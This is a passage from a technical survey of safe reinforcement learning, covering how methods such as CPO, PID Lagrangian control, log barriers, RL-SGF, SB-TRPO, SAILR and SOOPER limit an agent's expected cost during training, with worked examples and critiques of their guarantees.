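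CSTRL plans optimistically, even about cost, so its candidate policy may be over budget. Before running it, the agent calculates the highest expected cost $B$ that the candidate could have under any plausible costs and transition probabilities. If $B$ exceeds the budget, the agent runs the safe policy instead with probability

$$\psi = \frac{B - d}{B - c_0},$$

where $c_0$ is the safe policy's expected cost. The expected cost of this lottery is at most $\psi c_0 + (1-\psi)B$, which equals $d$.

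In the first section's example, the budget is 5, the safe policy has a cost of 3 and the maximum cost is 50. In the first episode $B$ is 50, so the agent runs the safe policy with probability $45/47$ and otherwise acts at random. As data lower $B$ to 20 and then to 9, the share of experimental episodes can rise from $2/47$ to $2/17$ and then to $1/3$. Once $B$ reaches 5, the agent no longer needs the safe policy.

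Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy CSTRL runs is within budget, but they count the lottery as part of the policy. If acting at random actually has an average cost of 40, the lottery in the first episode has an expected cost of about 4.6, which is within budget. But if the lottery selects acting at random, the agent runs a policy whose expected cost is eight times the budget. DOPE's guarantee has the same limitation, though less obviously, because its policies can randomise during the episode and the expected cost averages over those choices too.

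For each episode, CSTRL collects one trajectory with its main policy and another for each objective, to learn how well a safe policy can do on that objective alone. It returns the policy whose occupancy measure is the average of those of all its main policies. This policy is also within budget, because any average of occupancy measures within budget is too. However, the average depends on the true transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. The learner could instead pick one of its main policies at random, which gives the same expected rewards and cost.

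The bound on how far the returned policy falls short of the optimum has a leading term of order

$$\frac{H^5}{\xi^2}\sqrt{\frac{S^3A}{K}}.$$

The margin is squared here, so halving it quadruples the bound, and the agent needs 16 times as many episodes to compensate. A second version, PF-CSTRL, explores before it knows the weights. It can then compute a policy for any weights without running more episodes. Li and colleagues report no experiments with either version.

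Both versions require a safe policy and its expected cost, but extensions relax this. If the cost is unknown, the agent first runs the safe policy for up to

$$1 + \frac{8H^2\ln(4K/\delta)}{\xi^2}$$

episodes to estimate it, for a problem with one constraint. With 50 steps, a margin of 2, a million episodes and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 91,000 episodes. All of them are within budget.

If the safe policy is unknown too, the agent has to find one by trial and error. During this phase it may exceed the budget by at most $H$ per episode, but with high probability every policy it runs afterwards is within budget. For a single constraint, the phase lasts on the order of $H^4S^2A/\xi^2$ episodes, where $\xi$ is now the largest margin that any policy achieves. DOPE's bound for its initial phase has the same form, but DOPE runs a policy already known to be safe during those episodes.

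## How do policy-gradient methods limit cumulative cost during training?

Policy-gradient methods estimate a policy's expected cost from sampled trajectories and improve the policy in small steps. This lets them train neural networks on tasks far too large for the linear program or for separate counts of every state, action and step. The most common methods often exceed the budget during training. Others provably keep every training policy within budget, but the proofs require much more data than researchers use in practice.

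### Estimating cost from a batch of trajectories

The policy is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which takes in a state and outputs action probabilities. The agent runs a batch of trajectories and averages their total costs to estimate the expected cost $J_c(\theta)$. The policy gradient shows how this cost changes with the parameters:

$$\nabla J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_c(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

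Here $A_c(s,a)$ is the cost advantage, the extra expected future cost if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following its policy. At the fork from the earlier sections, suppose the robot takes the slow route through the zone, which costs 2, half the time and the detour, which costs 0, the other half. Its expected cost is 1, so entering the zone has an advantage of 1 and the detour has an advantage of −1. Moving against the gradient makes the robot enter the zone less often. In larger tasks, a second network, the cost critic, learns to predict the future cost from each state, and the algorithm estimates the advantages from these predictions. The same formula works for reward.

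These estimates are noisy. If the robot actually enters the zone 55% of the time, its expected cost is 1.1, but nearly a fifth of batches of 100 trajectories would have an average cost of 1 or less. The gradient is also only reliable near the current policy, because a very different policy would visit states that the batch doesn't cover. The algorithm therefore takes a small step, collects a new batch and repeats.

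### A multiplier that reacts too late

Lagrangian methods search for the optimal price of cost while the policy is still learning. After each batch, the policy takes a step that increases $J_r - \lambda J_c$, where $J_r$ is the expected reward, and the multiplier changes by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(\lambda_k + K_I\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d),\ 0\big).$$

The learning rate $K_I$ sets how fast the multiplier responds. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out that engineers call this rule integral control. Because the multiplier is a running sum of past constraint violations, it rises late and stays high after the cost has fallen back within the limit.

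The effect appears in a simple invented model where the budget is 25 and the right multiplier is 1. Each update changes the expected cost by $10(1-\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the current multiplier, and $K_I$ is 0.02. Training starts at a cost of 25 with a multiplier of zero. In the last two columns, the multiplier also includes a term equal to 0.05 times the current overspend.

| Update | Cost, standard rule | Multiplier | Cost, with extra term | Multiplier |
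|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.0 | 25 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 47 | 1.0 | 37 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 25 | 2.0 | 26 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.0 | 24 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 26 | 0.0 | 25 | 1.0 |

Under the standard rule, the cost is back at the budget after seven updates, but by then the multiplier is twice what it should be, so the cost keeps falling until it reaches 3. The multiplier then decreases while the cost is below the budget, and the cycle starts again.

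The extra term is the "P" in PID control, a standard technique for thermostats and motors that combines proportional, integral and derivative terms. Stooke and colleagues set the multiplier to

$$\lambda_k = \max\big(K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,D_k,\ 0\big),$$

where $\Delta_k = J_c(\pi_k) - d$ is the current overspend, $I_k = \max(I_{k-1} + \Delta_k, 0)$ is its running sum, and $D_k = \max(J_c(\pi_k) - J_c(\pi_{k-1}), 0)$ is the latest increase in cost. The proportional term shrinks as the cost approaches the budget, so the multiplier can start to fall before the cost gets there. The derivative term penalises a rising cost even while the agent is still within budget. The integral term is still necessary, because the other two vanish once the cost settles at the budget, and something has to hold the multiplier at its optimal value.

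They also give a mathematical reason for the damping. For the problem of minimising $f(x)$ subject to $g(x) = 0$, the standard method in continuous time obeys

$$\ddot{x} + A\,\dot{x} + \alpha\, g(x)\nabla g(x) = 0, \qquad A = \nabla^2 f + \lambda \nabla^2 g .$$

This is the equation of a damped spring, in which the last term pulls $x$ back to the constraint and $A$ provides the friction. A proportional term of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta\,\nabla g \nabla g^\top$ to $A$. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can only add friction.

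Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in Safety Gym. The standard rule made costs oscillate or overshoot in most environments. A higher $K_I$ reduced the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. On all four tasks where they compared a wide range of learning rates, the proportional term reduced the total cost above the limit during training for $K_I$ below 0.1. On one of these tasks, in which a four-legged robot had to press buttons, the derivative term also removed the overshoot.

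The controller's settings depend on the units of reward. If every reward is 10 times larger, the optimal multiplier is too, and $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ must increase with it. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. Learning then looked nearly the same when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

The evidence that PID control makes training safer is only experimental. Existing convergence proofs for Lagrangian methods concern the policy that training converges to. They also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this may leave the policy over the cost limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect.

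### Checking the cost before each update

A Lagrangian method raises the price after the agent has overspent. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead predict the cost of the next policy and reject updates that would exceed the budget. Their algorithm, CPO, is based on the problem

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\pi}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \\
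\text{subject to}\quad & J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d, \\
& \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta .
\end{aligned}$$

The left side of the first constraint is the predicted cost. It combines the new policy's actions with the states that the current policy $\pi_k$ visits, so the algorithm can estimate it from the latest batch. The second constraint defines the trust region by limiting the average KL divergence, a measure of how much the action probabilities change, to a step size $\delta$. In a state with two equally likely actions, $\delta = 0.01$ allows a change from 50% to about 57%.

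The prediction doesn't account for the new policy visiting different states. Suppose the robot at the fork enters the zone half the time and, once inside, goes fast half the time, so its expected cost is $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. An update raises both probabilities to 57%. CPO predicts a cost of $1.5 + 0.07 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 0.07 \times 2 = 1.78$, while the true cost is $0.57 \times 3.14$, or about 1.79. With a budget of 1.78, CPO would accept this update and exceed the budget by about 0.01.

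#### How far can one update overspend?

Achiam and colleagues prove that if $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the problem above, then

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

$\epsilon_c$ is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the cost advantage averaged over the new policy's actions. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_c = 1$, the bound allows an excess of $0.141 \times 0.99 / 0.0001$, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost of a trajectory can't exceed 100, so with these numbers the bound doesn't exclude any possible cost.

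The bound still helps show what makes the prediction fail. The excess shrinks to zero with the step size, which justifies predicting the cost from old data when steps are small enough. To guarantee an excess of at most 1 in this example, the designer would need a $\delta$ of about $5 \times 10^{-9}$. In practice, the error often falls faster than $\sqrt{\delta}$ because $\epsilon_c$ also shrinks, and is zero if the policy doesn't change. At the fork, the error was the product of two small changes. But the trust region limits only the average change, so the policy may change a lot in a state that the agent rarely visits, and $\epsilon_c$ can stay large. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends this analysis, notes that such bounds loosen as $\gamma$ approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks to match. These bounds also leave out errors in the estimated costs and advantages.

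Achiam and colleagues also describe an update that guarantees every later policy is within budget if the first one is. It adds a worst-case penalty, proportional to $\sqrt{\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, to the predicted cost. But in the example above, with 1 unit of budget to spare, one such update could move a 50% action probability only to about 50.005%, even if the predicted cost stayed the same. CPO therefore uses the trust region in practice, so its safety during training is only approximate.

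#### What CPO does in practice

The practical version further approximates reward and cost as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, which leaves a small problem that it can solve quickly. It computes a new multiplier for every update, without taking past constraint violations into account. CPO then shortens the step if the batch suggests that it would violate a constraint. If no step in the trust region has a predicted cost within the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and reduces cost as fast as possible. To leave a safety margin, Achiam and colleagues also add a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost of each time step.

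"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests CPO on simulated robots trained to run in a circle wider than the safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the expected cost close to the limit, though in most of these tests the limit applied to the true cost plus an extra term. Without that term, the true cost was still nearly within the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region kept to the limit less consistently. On one task, its four-legged robot stayed roughly within the limit until about update 350, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could increase. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot safe but could greatly reduce its reward.

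Fixed penalties were even harder to set. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the four-legged robot accumulated enormous costs, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The fine for the self-driving car in the first section had the same problem.

### Barriers that steepen near the budget

Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, apply the logarithmic barrier from their reach-avoid method to ordinary cost budgets. For a single budget, their learner maximises

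$$J_r(\theta) + \eta \log\big(d - J_c(\theta)\big), \quad\text{with gradient}\quad \nabla J_r(\theta) - \frac{\eta}{d - J_c(\theta)}\,\nabla J_c(\theta).$$

The fraction $\eta/(d - J_c)$ acts as the multiplier. It depends only on how much of the budget the current policy leaves unused, so it can't lag behind as a running sum does. With $\eta = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.1 when the policy leaves 1 unit unused and 2 when it leaves 0.05.

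At the fork, suppose the robot enters the zone with probability $x$ and always goes slowly. Its reward is $6 + 3x$ and its cost is $2x$, so with a budget of 1 it maximises $6 + 3x + 0.1\log(1 - 2x)$. The best $x$ is about 0.467, which leaves 0.067 of the budget unused and gives a reward of 7.4, against an optimum of 7.5. The multiplier settles at $0.1/0.067$, or 1.5, which is the optimal multiplier from the linear program. A smaller $\eta$ would bring the reward closer to 7.5 but also bring the robot's cost closer to the limit.

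Like the reach-avoid method, the LB-SGD algorithm takes shorter steps near the limit so that no update crosses the barrier. It also needs more data there, because the number of trajectories required for an accurate gradient grows as the inverse fourth power of the distance to the limit. Halving the distance takes 16 times as many trajectories.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every policy LB-SGD runs is within budget. The proof assumes that:

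- the designers supply a starting policy with a known safety margin;
- near the limit, some change to the parameters always reduces the cost at a minimum rate;
- the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters.

The final policy will also be close to optimal only if the policy stays random enough during training to keep exploring and the network is flexible enough to represent good policies. A softmax policy, the usual choice for discrete actions, explores too little as it becomes deterministic, so designers have to restrict its parameters.

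Like the reach-avoid method, LB-SGD needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ samples to come within about $\epsilon$ of the best reward, ignoring logarithms. The method by Bai and colleagues, which keeps only the average violation at zero, needs $1/\epsilon^4$, so for $\epsilon = 0.1$ the stronger guarantee requires about 100 times as much data. Other factors in the LB-SGD bound matter more than this difference. With one constraint, the bound includes $(1-\gamma)^{-22}$, which is $10^{44}$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. No agent could collect that much data, and Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether safe exploration requires it or their analysis overestimates the amount. In a small grid world, LB-SGD stayed safe without manual tuning of its step size. Two competing methods also stayed safe, but only after Ni and Kamgarpour tuned those methods' step sizes by hand.

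#### A trust region that excludes unsafe policies

*Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization*, or C-TRPO, the method that *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) introduces, puts the barrier into the trust region instead of the objective. It measures the size of an update by

$$\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) + \beta\, D_\phi(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta,$$

where $D_\phi$ grows sharply if the new policy leaves much less of the budget unused. To see how this works, take a logarithmic barrier. If the unused budget falls from $u$ to $u'$, then

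$$D_\phi = \frac{u'}{u} - 1 - \log\frac{u'}{u},$$

which becomes infinite as $u'$ approaches zero. With $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, one update can use up at most about 13% of what is left, however little that is. The agent can approach the limit over many updates but can't cross it in one.

Because C-TRPO still maximises the plain reward, its barrier doesn't keep the final policy away from the cost limit, unlike the barrier that reduced the robot's reward to 7.4. *Embedding Safety into RL* proves that an idealised, continuous-time version converges to the best safe policy. This version is also safe throughout training. With neural networks, though, C-TRPO makes only a first-order estimate of the change in cost from samples, as *CSPO* (2026) explains. The practical method is therefore only approximately safe, and it needs a recovery step like CPO's for when a policy turns out to be unsafe.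 In the original experiments, it had smaller violations than common alternatives and competitive returns.

### Steps that preserve part of the budget

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much of the unused budget each update can consume. Their algorithm, RL-SGF, chooses a change $\Delta$ to the parameters by solving

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\Delta}\quad & \nabla J_r(\theta)^\top \Delta - \frac{1}{2h}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \\
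\text{subject to}\quad & \alpha h\,\big(J_c(\theta) - d\big) + \nabla J_c(\theta)^\top \Delta + \frac{1}{2h}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \le 0 ,
\end{aligned}$$

where $h$ sets the step size and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the policy may approach the limit. The squared term in the constraint allows for the gradient changing along the way. If the gradient of the cost changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

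$$J_c(\theta + \Delta) \le J_c(\theta) + \nabla J_c(\theta)^\top\Delta + \frac{L}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 .$$

As long as $h$ is less than $1/L$, combining the two inequalities gives

$$d - J_c(\theta+\Delta) \ge (1 - \alpha h)\big(d - J_c(\theta)\big).$$

With $\alpha h = 0.5$, if one policy's cost is 2 units below the budget, the next policy's cost must be at least 1 unit below it.

With exact costs and gradients, each update provably turns a safe policy into another safe policy. With estimates, this holds with high probability if the batch is large enough. Mestres and colleagues give a formula for the batch size, which grows as the policy approaches the cost limit. In their main test, a simulated robot moves around obstacles for about 50 steps. If a policy is 0.2 below its cost limit and the next update is very small, the formula requires about 620,000 trajectories to estimate the cost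 well enough for a 5% error probability. The experiment used 100 per update, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good safety record observed there.

| Task | Algorithm | Average return at the end | Training policies estimated to be safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot | Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 0 | −53.0 | 26.7% |
| Simple robot | Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 4 | −55.5 | 85.4% |
| Simple robot | CPO | −41.3 | 99.9% |
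| Simple robot | RL-SGF | −40.0 | 100.0% |
| Wheeled robot | Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 0 | −60.5 | 2.2% |
| Wheeled robot | Lagrangian, multiplier starts at 4 | −60.7 | 83.3% |
| Wheeled robot | CPO | −61.5 | 99.7% |
| Wheeled robot | RL-SGF | −48.0 | 99.8% |

The 100.0% is rounded from 99.96%, so a few policies were over the limit. The wheeled robot usually started with an unsafe policy, and both CPO and RL-SGF recovered much faster than the Lagrangian method. CPO was nearly as safe as RL-SGF but earned less reward, especially on the second task. The comparison used a simplified CPO that measures the trust region by the distance between parameters, which may have put CPO at a disadvantage.

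#### What "anytime" means here

Mestres and colleagues call their method, RL-SGF, "anytime" because the designer can stop training after any update and have a safe policy. The anytime constraint in the earlier sections instead limits the running total cost at every moment of a trajectory. RL-SGF limits only the expected total cost, so individual trajectories may still exceed the limit.

As before, a small enough budget for unsafe steps also limits the probability that any occur. In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), Mestres and colleagues discount the unsafe steps and set the budget at $\gamma^T\delta$ for a trajectory of $T$ steps, which keeps the agent in the safe set throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$. (The published formula adds the budget to the cost, but the argument requires subtracting it.) With 50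 steps, $\gamma = 0.98$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the budget is about 0.018.

The same paper's algorithm, RSGF-RL, reuses trajectories from earlier policies to reduce the need for new data. It weights each old trajectory by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy than under the policy that produced it. This weight is the product of the probability ratios at each step, so small changes compound. For a 51-step trajectory, the weight is about 2.7 if every action has become 2% more likely, and about 129 if every action has become 10% more likely. When weights grow this large, a few trajectories can dominate the estimate, so old data helps mainly when the policy has changed little.

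RSGF-RL also handles several budgets. With $q$ budgets and a large enough batch for each update, all the policies over $H$ updates are safe with probability at least $1 - 2qH\delta$. For 1,500 updates, one budget and an overall failure probability of 5%, $\delta$ must be about 0.000017. Mestres and colleagues also prove that, under further conditions, the policies converge to points where no small change within budget would improve the reward. A very different policy might do better.

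### Aiming for zero cost

The log barrier can't work with a budget of zero because that leaves no safety margin. CPO can run with a zero budget, but many of its updates are then recovery steps, which ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues show how this can trap an agent, using an example in which entering a room earns a reward of 1. Inside the room, one action may cause harm and another is safe. The best policy always enters and takes the safe action. But an agent that sometimes takes the harmful action at first can also reduce its cost by entering less often, and CPO's updates never make it enter more often. If it starts by entering half the time, it can never earn more than half the best reward.

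Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, asks for only part of the possible cost reduction at each update:

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\big(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\big), \quad \bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k \,\|\, \pi) \le \delta,$$

where $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost available inside the trust region. The safety bias $\beta$ is 0.75 in the main experiments. With $\beta = 1$, the rule reduces to CPO for a zero budget. A lower value leaves the agent some freedom to pursue reward, so it can learn the safe action inside the room instead of staying out.

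The practical version calculates one step that increases reward as much as possible and another that reduces cost as much as possible, then mixes them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 2. With $\beta = 0.75$, the mixture must lower the cost by $0.75 \times 2 = 1.5$, so the weights are $5/6$ on the cost step and $1/6$ on the reward step.

For finite problems and exact updates, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable level and, if $\beta$ is below 1, that the reward converges to the highest achievable at that cost. The cost falls with each exact update, but early policies may be very unsafe, so the result does not guarantee safety during training.

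SB-TRPO was compared with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with every baseline's cost budget set to zero. The table shows results on two of those tasks for methods from this section. "Safe return" counts the return of any episode with a nonzero cost as zero.

| Algorithm | Car Circle: safe return | Episodes with zero cost | Point Goal: safe return | Episodes with zero cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
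| SB-TRPO | 7.5 | 99% | 1.6 | 68% |
| Lagrangian (TRPO) | 11 | 81% | 0.09 | 79% |
| PID Lagrangian | 0.96 | 91% | −1.8 | 81% |
| CPO | 0.96 | 99% | −1.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | 0.54 | 97% | −2.2 | 88% |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and collected nearly eight times as much reward. On Point Goal, it was the only one of these methods to make real progress, but it was the least safe. Wagner and colleagues attributed CPO's low returns on Car Circle to its updates, which were mostly perpendicular to the reward gradient or pointed away from it. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly within 60 to 70 degrees of the reward gradient.

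The baselines were also tested with a budget of 15 to see whether a positive budget would be a better compromise. On the easier tasks, the agents became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, rewards rose modestly and safety fell. These results are a good argument against using a positive budget when the aim is zero harm, but not against budgets for wear or energy.

Even with a cost budget of zero, nearly a third of SB-TRPO's episodes on Point Goal included at least one violation at the end of training. Wagner and colleagues attribute these violations partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradients, which affect all the methods they tested, and recommend additional safeguards when the trained policy is deployed.

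## Can a fallback policy keep trajectories within budget?

The methods in the previous section adjust the policy between batches of trajectories, so they can't correct a trajectory that has already started to go wrong. A fallback policy can take over partway through. The agent follows the learning policy while the cautious fallback could still finish the trajectory within budget, and switches to the fallback before that stops being true. For example, a delivery robot might try new routes as long as it has enough charge left to drive home by a route it knows.

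### The switching test in SOOPER

In January 2026, Wendl and colleagues published SOOPER, a fallback method for continuous control. The designers supply the fallback policy and a set of plausible models of the environment. After episode $n$, the agent predicts that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to the state $\mu_n(s,a)$, with uncertainty $\sigma_n(s,a)$. A model $\tilde f$ is plausible if, for every state and action,

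$$|\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n\,\sigma_n(s,a),$$

where $\beta_n$ sets the width of the band. A model also has to fit the bands from all earlier episodes, so the set can only shrink.

Next, the agent needs a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's future cost. Ideally it would use the plausible model that makes this cost highest, but finding that model is intractable. SOOPER instead uses the central prediction $\mu_n$ and adds a surcharge for uncertainty to the cost of every step, much as the algorithms for finite problems do:

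$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda\,\lVert\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

The expectation is over simulated trajectories that start in state $s$ with action $a$ and then follow the fallback. Wendl and colleagues prove that if $\lambda$ is large enough, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the expected cost in every plausible model.

The agent also keeps a running total of the discounted cost so far, $C_t = \sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)$. When the learning policy proposes an action $a_t$, the agent takes it only if

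$$C_t + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

Suppose there is no discounting, the budget is 25 and the agent has used 18. If the estimate is 5, the predicted total is 23, so the learning policy acts. If the estimate is 8, the predicted total is 26, so the fallback takes over. In the safety proof, the fallback then stays in control until the trajectory ends.

The surcharge is larger early in training, so the switch happens sooner. If the fallback's predicted cost is 4 and the surcharge adds 10, the learning policy has to hand over control once the agent has accumulated a cost of 11. When more data have reduced the surcharge to 1, the learning policy can act until the accumulated cost reaches 20.

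### Training in a simulation that ends at the switch

SOOPER trains the learning policy on simulated trajectories from its own model. A simulated trajectory ends when the switching test fails, and the policy receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the fallback would earn from there. Suppose this estimate is 10 at a junction where a shortcut would trigger the switch. The shortcut is then worth 10, so the policy learns to take another route if that route earns 15 without triggering the switch. The simulated problem has no separate constraint, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it.

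When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learning policy received no signal that its actions would trigger the fallback, and the agent continued to incur high costs on both tasks they tried. With the endings in place, the policy relied on the fallback less and less during training.

The simulated reward also includes a bonus for visiting states and actions where the model is uncertain. An agent that looks for reward only among policies it already knows to be safe may never find the best one, because it may need data from states that earn no reward to certify that policy. For example, a car might need to practise on gravel before it can certify a faster route that is partly gravel. In a test where the agent had to swing up a pole attached to a cart, a medium-sized bonus worked best. The agent explored too little with a smaller bonus and gave up too much reward with a larger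 one.

### What the theorems promise

Wendl and colleagues state two main results. With high probability, the expected cost of every episode is within budget, and the cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes. As in the first section, they assume smoothness and a fallback that meets the budget in every initially plausible model. They also assume that:

- from every state, the fallback's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy;
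- the uncertainty is calibrated, meaning that the true dynamics stay inside the band in every episode with high probability;
- the designers can bound how fast the dynamics, rewards and costs change, and the noise is Gaussian.

The regret bound is of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ episodes, where $\Gamma$ measures how much one can learn about the dynamics from the data. This is sublinear only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which requires very smooth dynamics. The bound also includes a constant that grows exponentially as the fallback becomes less random. For a single action between −1 and 1, and a fallback whose actions have a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponential factor is about $10^{87}$. The theorem therefore gives no useful estimate of how long learning takes.

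Individual trajectories can exceed the budget even if the expected cost is within it. The estimate of 5 in the example above is an average. If the fallback incurs no cost nine times in ten and a cost of 50 otherwise, one such trajectory in ten ends with a total cost of 68. To keep every trajectory within budget, the agent would have to use the highest cost the fallback could incur instead of the average. Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so that highest cost may be over budget from the start.

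The proof of the safety theorem also has a gap when outcomes are random. Suppose the budget is 5, and the learning policy keeps choosing an action that has a 1% chance of causing an accident with a cost of 400 and otherwise has zero cost. The fallback has zero cost unless there has been an accident. The action has an expected cost of 4, so it passes the test. If there is no accident, the running total stays at zero, and the same action passes again. Over ten such actions, the chance of an accident is 9.6% and the expected cost is about 38, more than seven times the budget, even though the agent's model is perfect.

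The proof shows that the average over all outcomes of one action is within budget if the fallback takes over after every outcome. But the fallback takes over only after bad outcomes, and the learning policy can take another risk after good ones, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the average stays within budget. If neither the environment nor the fallback is random, the test keeps every trajectory within budget as long as the true dynamics are inside the band.

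### Charging for risk when the agent takes it

An earlier method, SAILR, avoids this problem by limiting the extra risk of each action. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, designed it for tasks where the harm is a single irreversible event, such as a walking robot falling over. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the estimated discounted probability of that event if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows the fallback $\mu$. The fallback takes over if

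$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\mu) > \eta .$$

The left-hand side is the cost advantage from the previous section, here measured relative to the fallback. No running total is involved.

By a standard lemma, the expected cost of any policy equals the fallback's expected cost plus the expected discounted sum of these advantages along the policy's trajectories. If each advantage is at most $\eta$, the sum is at most $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 0.0005$, the learning policy adds at most 5 percentage points to the fallback's risk. Errors in $Q$ add another term of the same form. Because the event can happen only once per trajectory, this bound also limits the probability that a trajectory fails.

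The same lemma suggests a way to fix SOOPER's test. The agent could start with an allowance equal to the budget minus the fallback's expected cost. Each time it acts, it would deduct the action's expected extra cost, whatever the outcome. In the accident example, the first gamble would use 4 of the 5 units, and the agent would refuse the second.

SAILR's fallback only needs to be safe from the start of the task, so the agent could later reach a state where the fallback fails 90% of the time. A cap on total risk would probably rule out every action there and trigger the fallback, which would usually fail. SAILR instead lets the learning policy try any action that is not noticeably worse than following the fallback.

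During training, SAILR treats each intervention as the end of the learning policy's trajectory and assigns a reward of −1. Wagener and colleagues prove that a nearly optimal policy for this modified task is almost as safe as the fallback, even when it runs without the fallback. In their experiments on simulated robots, SAILR produced only a small fraction as many unsafe trajectories during training as standard constrained methods did.

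Interventions can reduce the learned policy's return. If the best policy would trigger an intervention with probability $P$, the learned policy's return may be up to $2P/(1-\gamma)$ lower than the best policy's. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100, so $P = 0.01$ allows a loss of 2, while $P = 0.5$ allows a loss of 100 and makes the bound useless. Wagener and colleagues suggest reducing $P$ by using new data to improve the estimate of $Q$. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR gives no formal conditions under which the interventions eventually stop.

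### How SOOPER performed

The practical version of SOOPER trains an ensemble of neural networks to predict the next state, and measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. It also learns the reward and cost functions.

#### Simulated tasks

The main experiment covered five simulated tasks: swinging up a pole, walking with two different robots, steering a robot around hazards, and driving a race car. Three come from the Real-World RL suite and one from Safety Gym. For each task, Wendl and colleagues trained a fallback policy under altered dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, then continued training under the true dynamics. The race car's fallback policy came from a model that ignores how the tyres interact with the ground.

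The experiments compared SOOPER with SAILR and two standard algorithms for CMDPs, CRPO and Primal-Dual, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All the methods started from the same fallback policy, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on every task. The baselines did not always stay within budget, and wherever one did, SOOPER's final reward was at least as high. However, the reported costs are averages over 128 trajectories, so they indicate whether the expected cost was within budget but could hide a few trajectories with very high costs.

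In a second experiment, the agent had to swing up the pole while keeping the cart between two lines, using only camera images (three consecutive greyscale frames of 64 × 64 pixels). SOOPER came close to the best possible reward, and Wendl and colleagues report that it was the only method in the comparison to meet the constraint throughout.

In a third experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained a fallback on recorded data instead of in a simulator. They used 2 million steps from a Safety Gym navigation task and penalized the fallback for straying from the data. SOOPER then improved on this fallback without exceeding the budget and earned more reward than all the baselines.

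#### A real car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its steering and position measurements. The cost of hitting a tyre was the car's kinetic energy, so faster collisions had a higher cost. Leaving the arena also had a cost.

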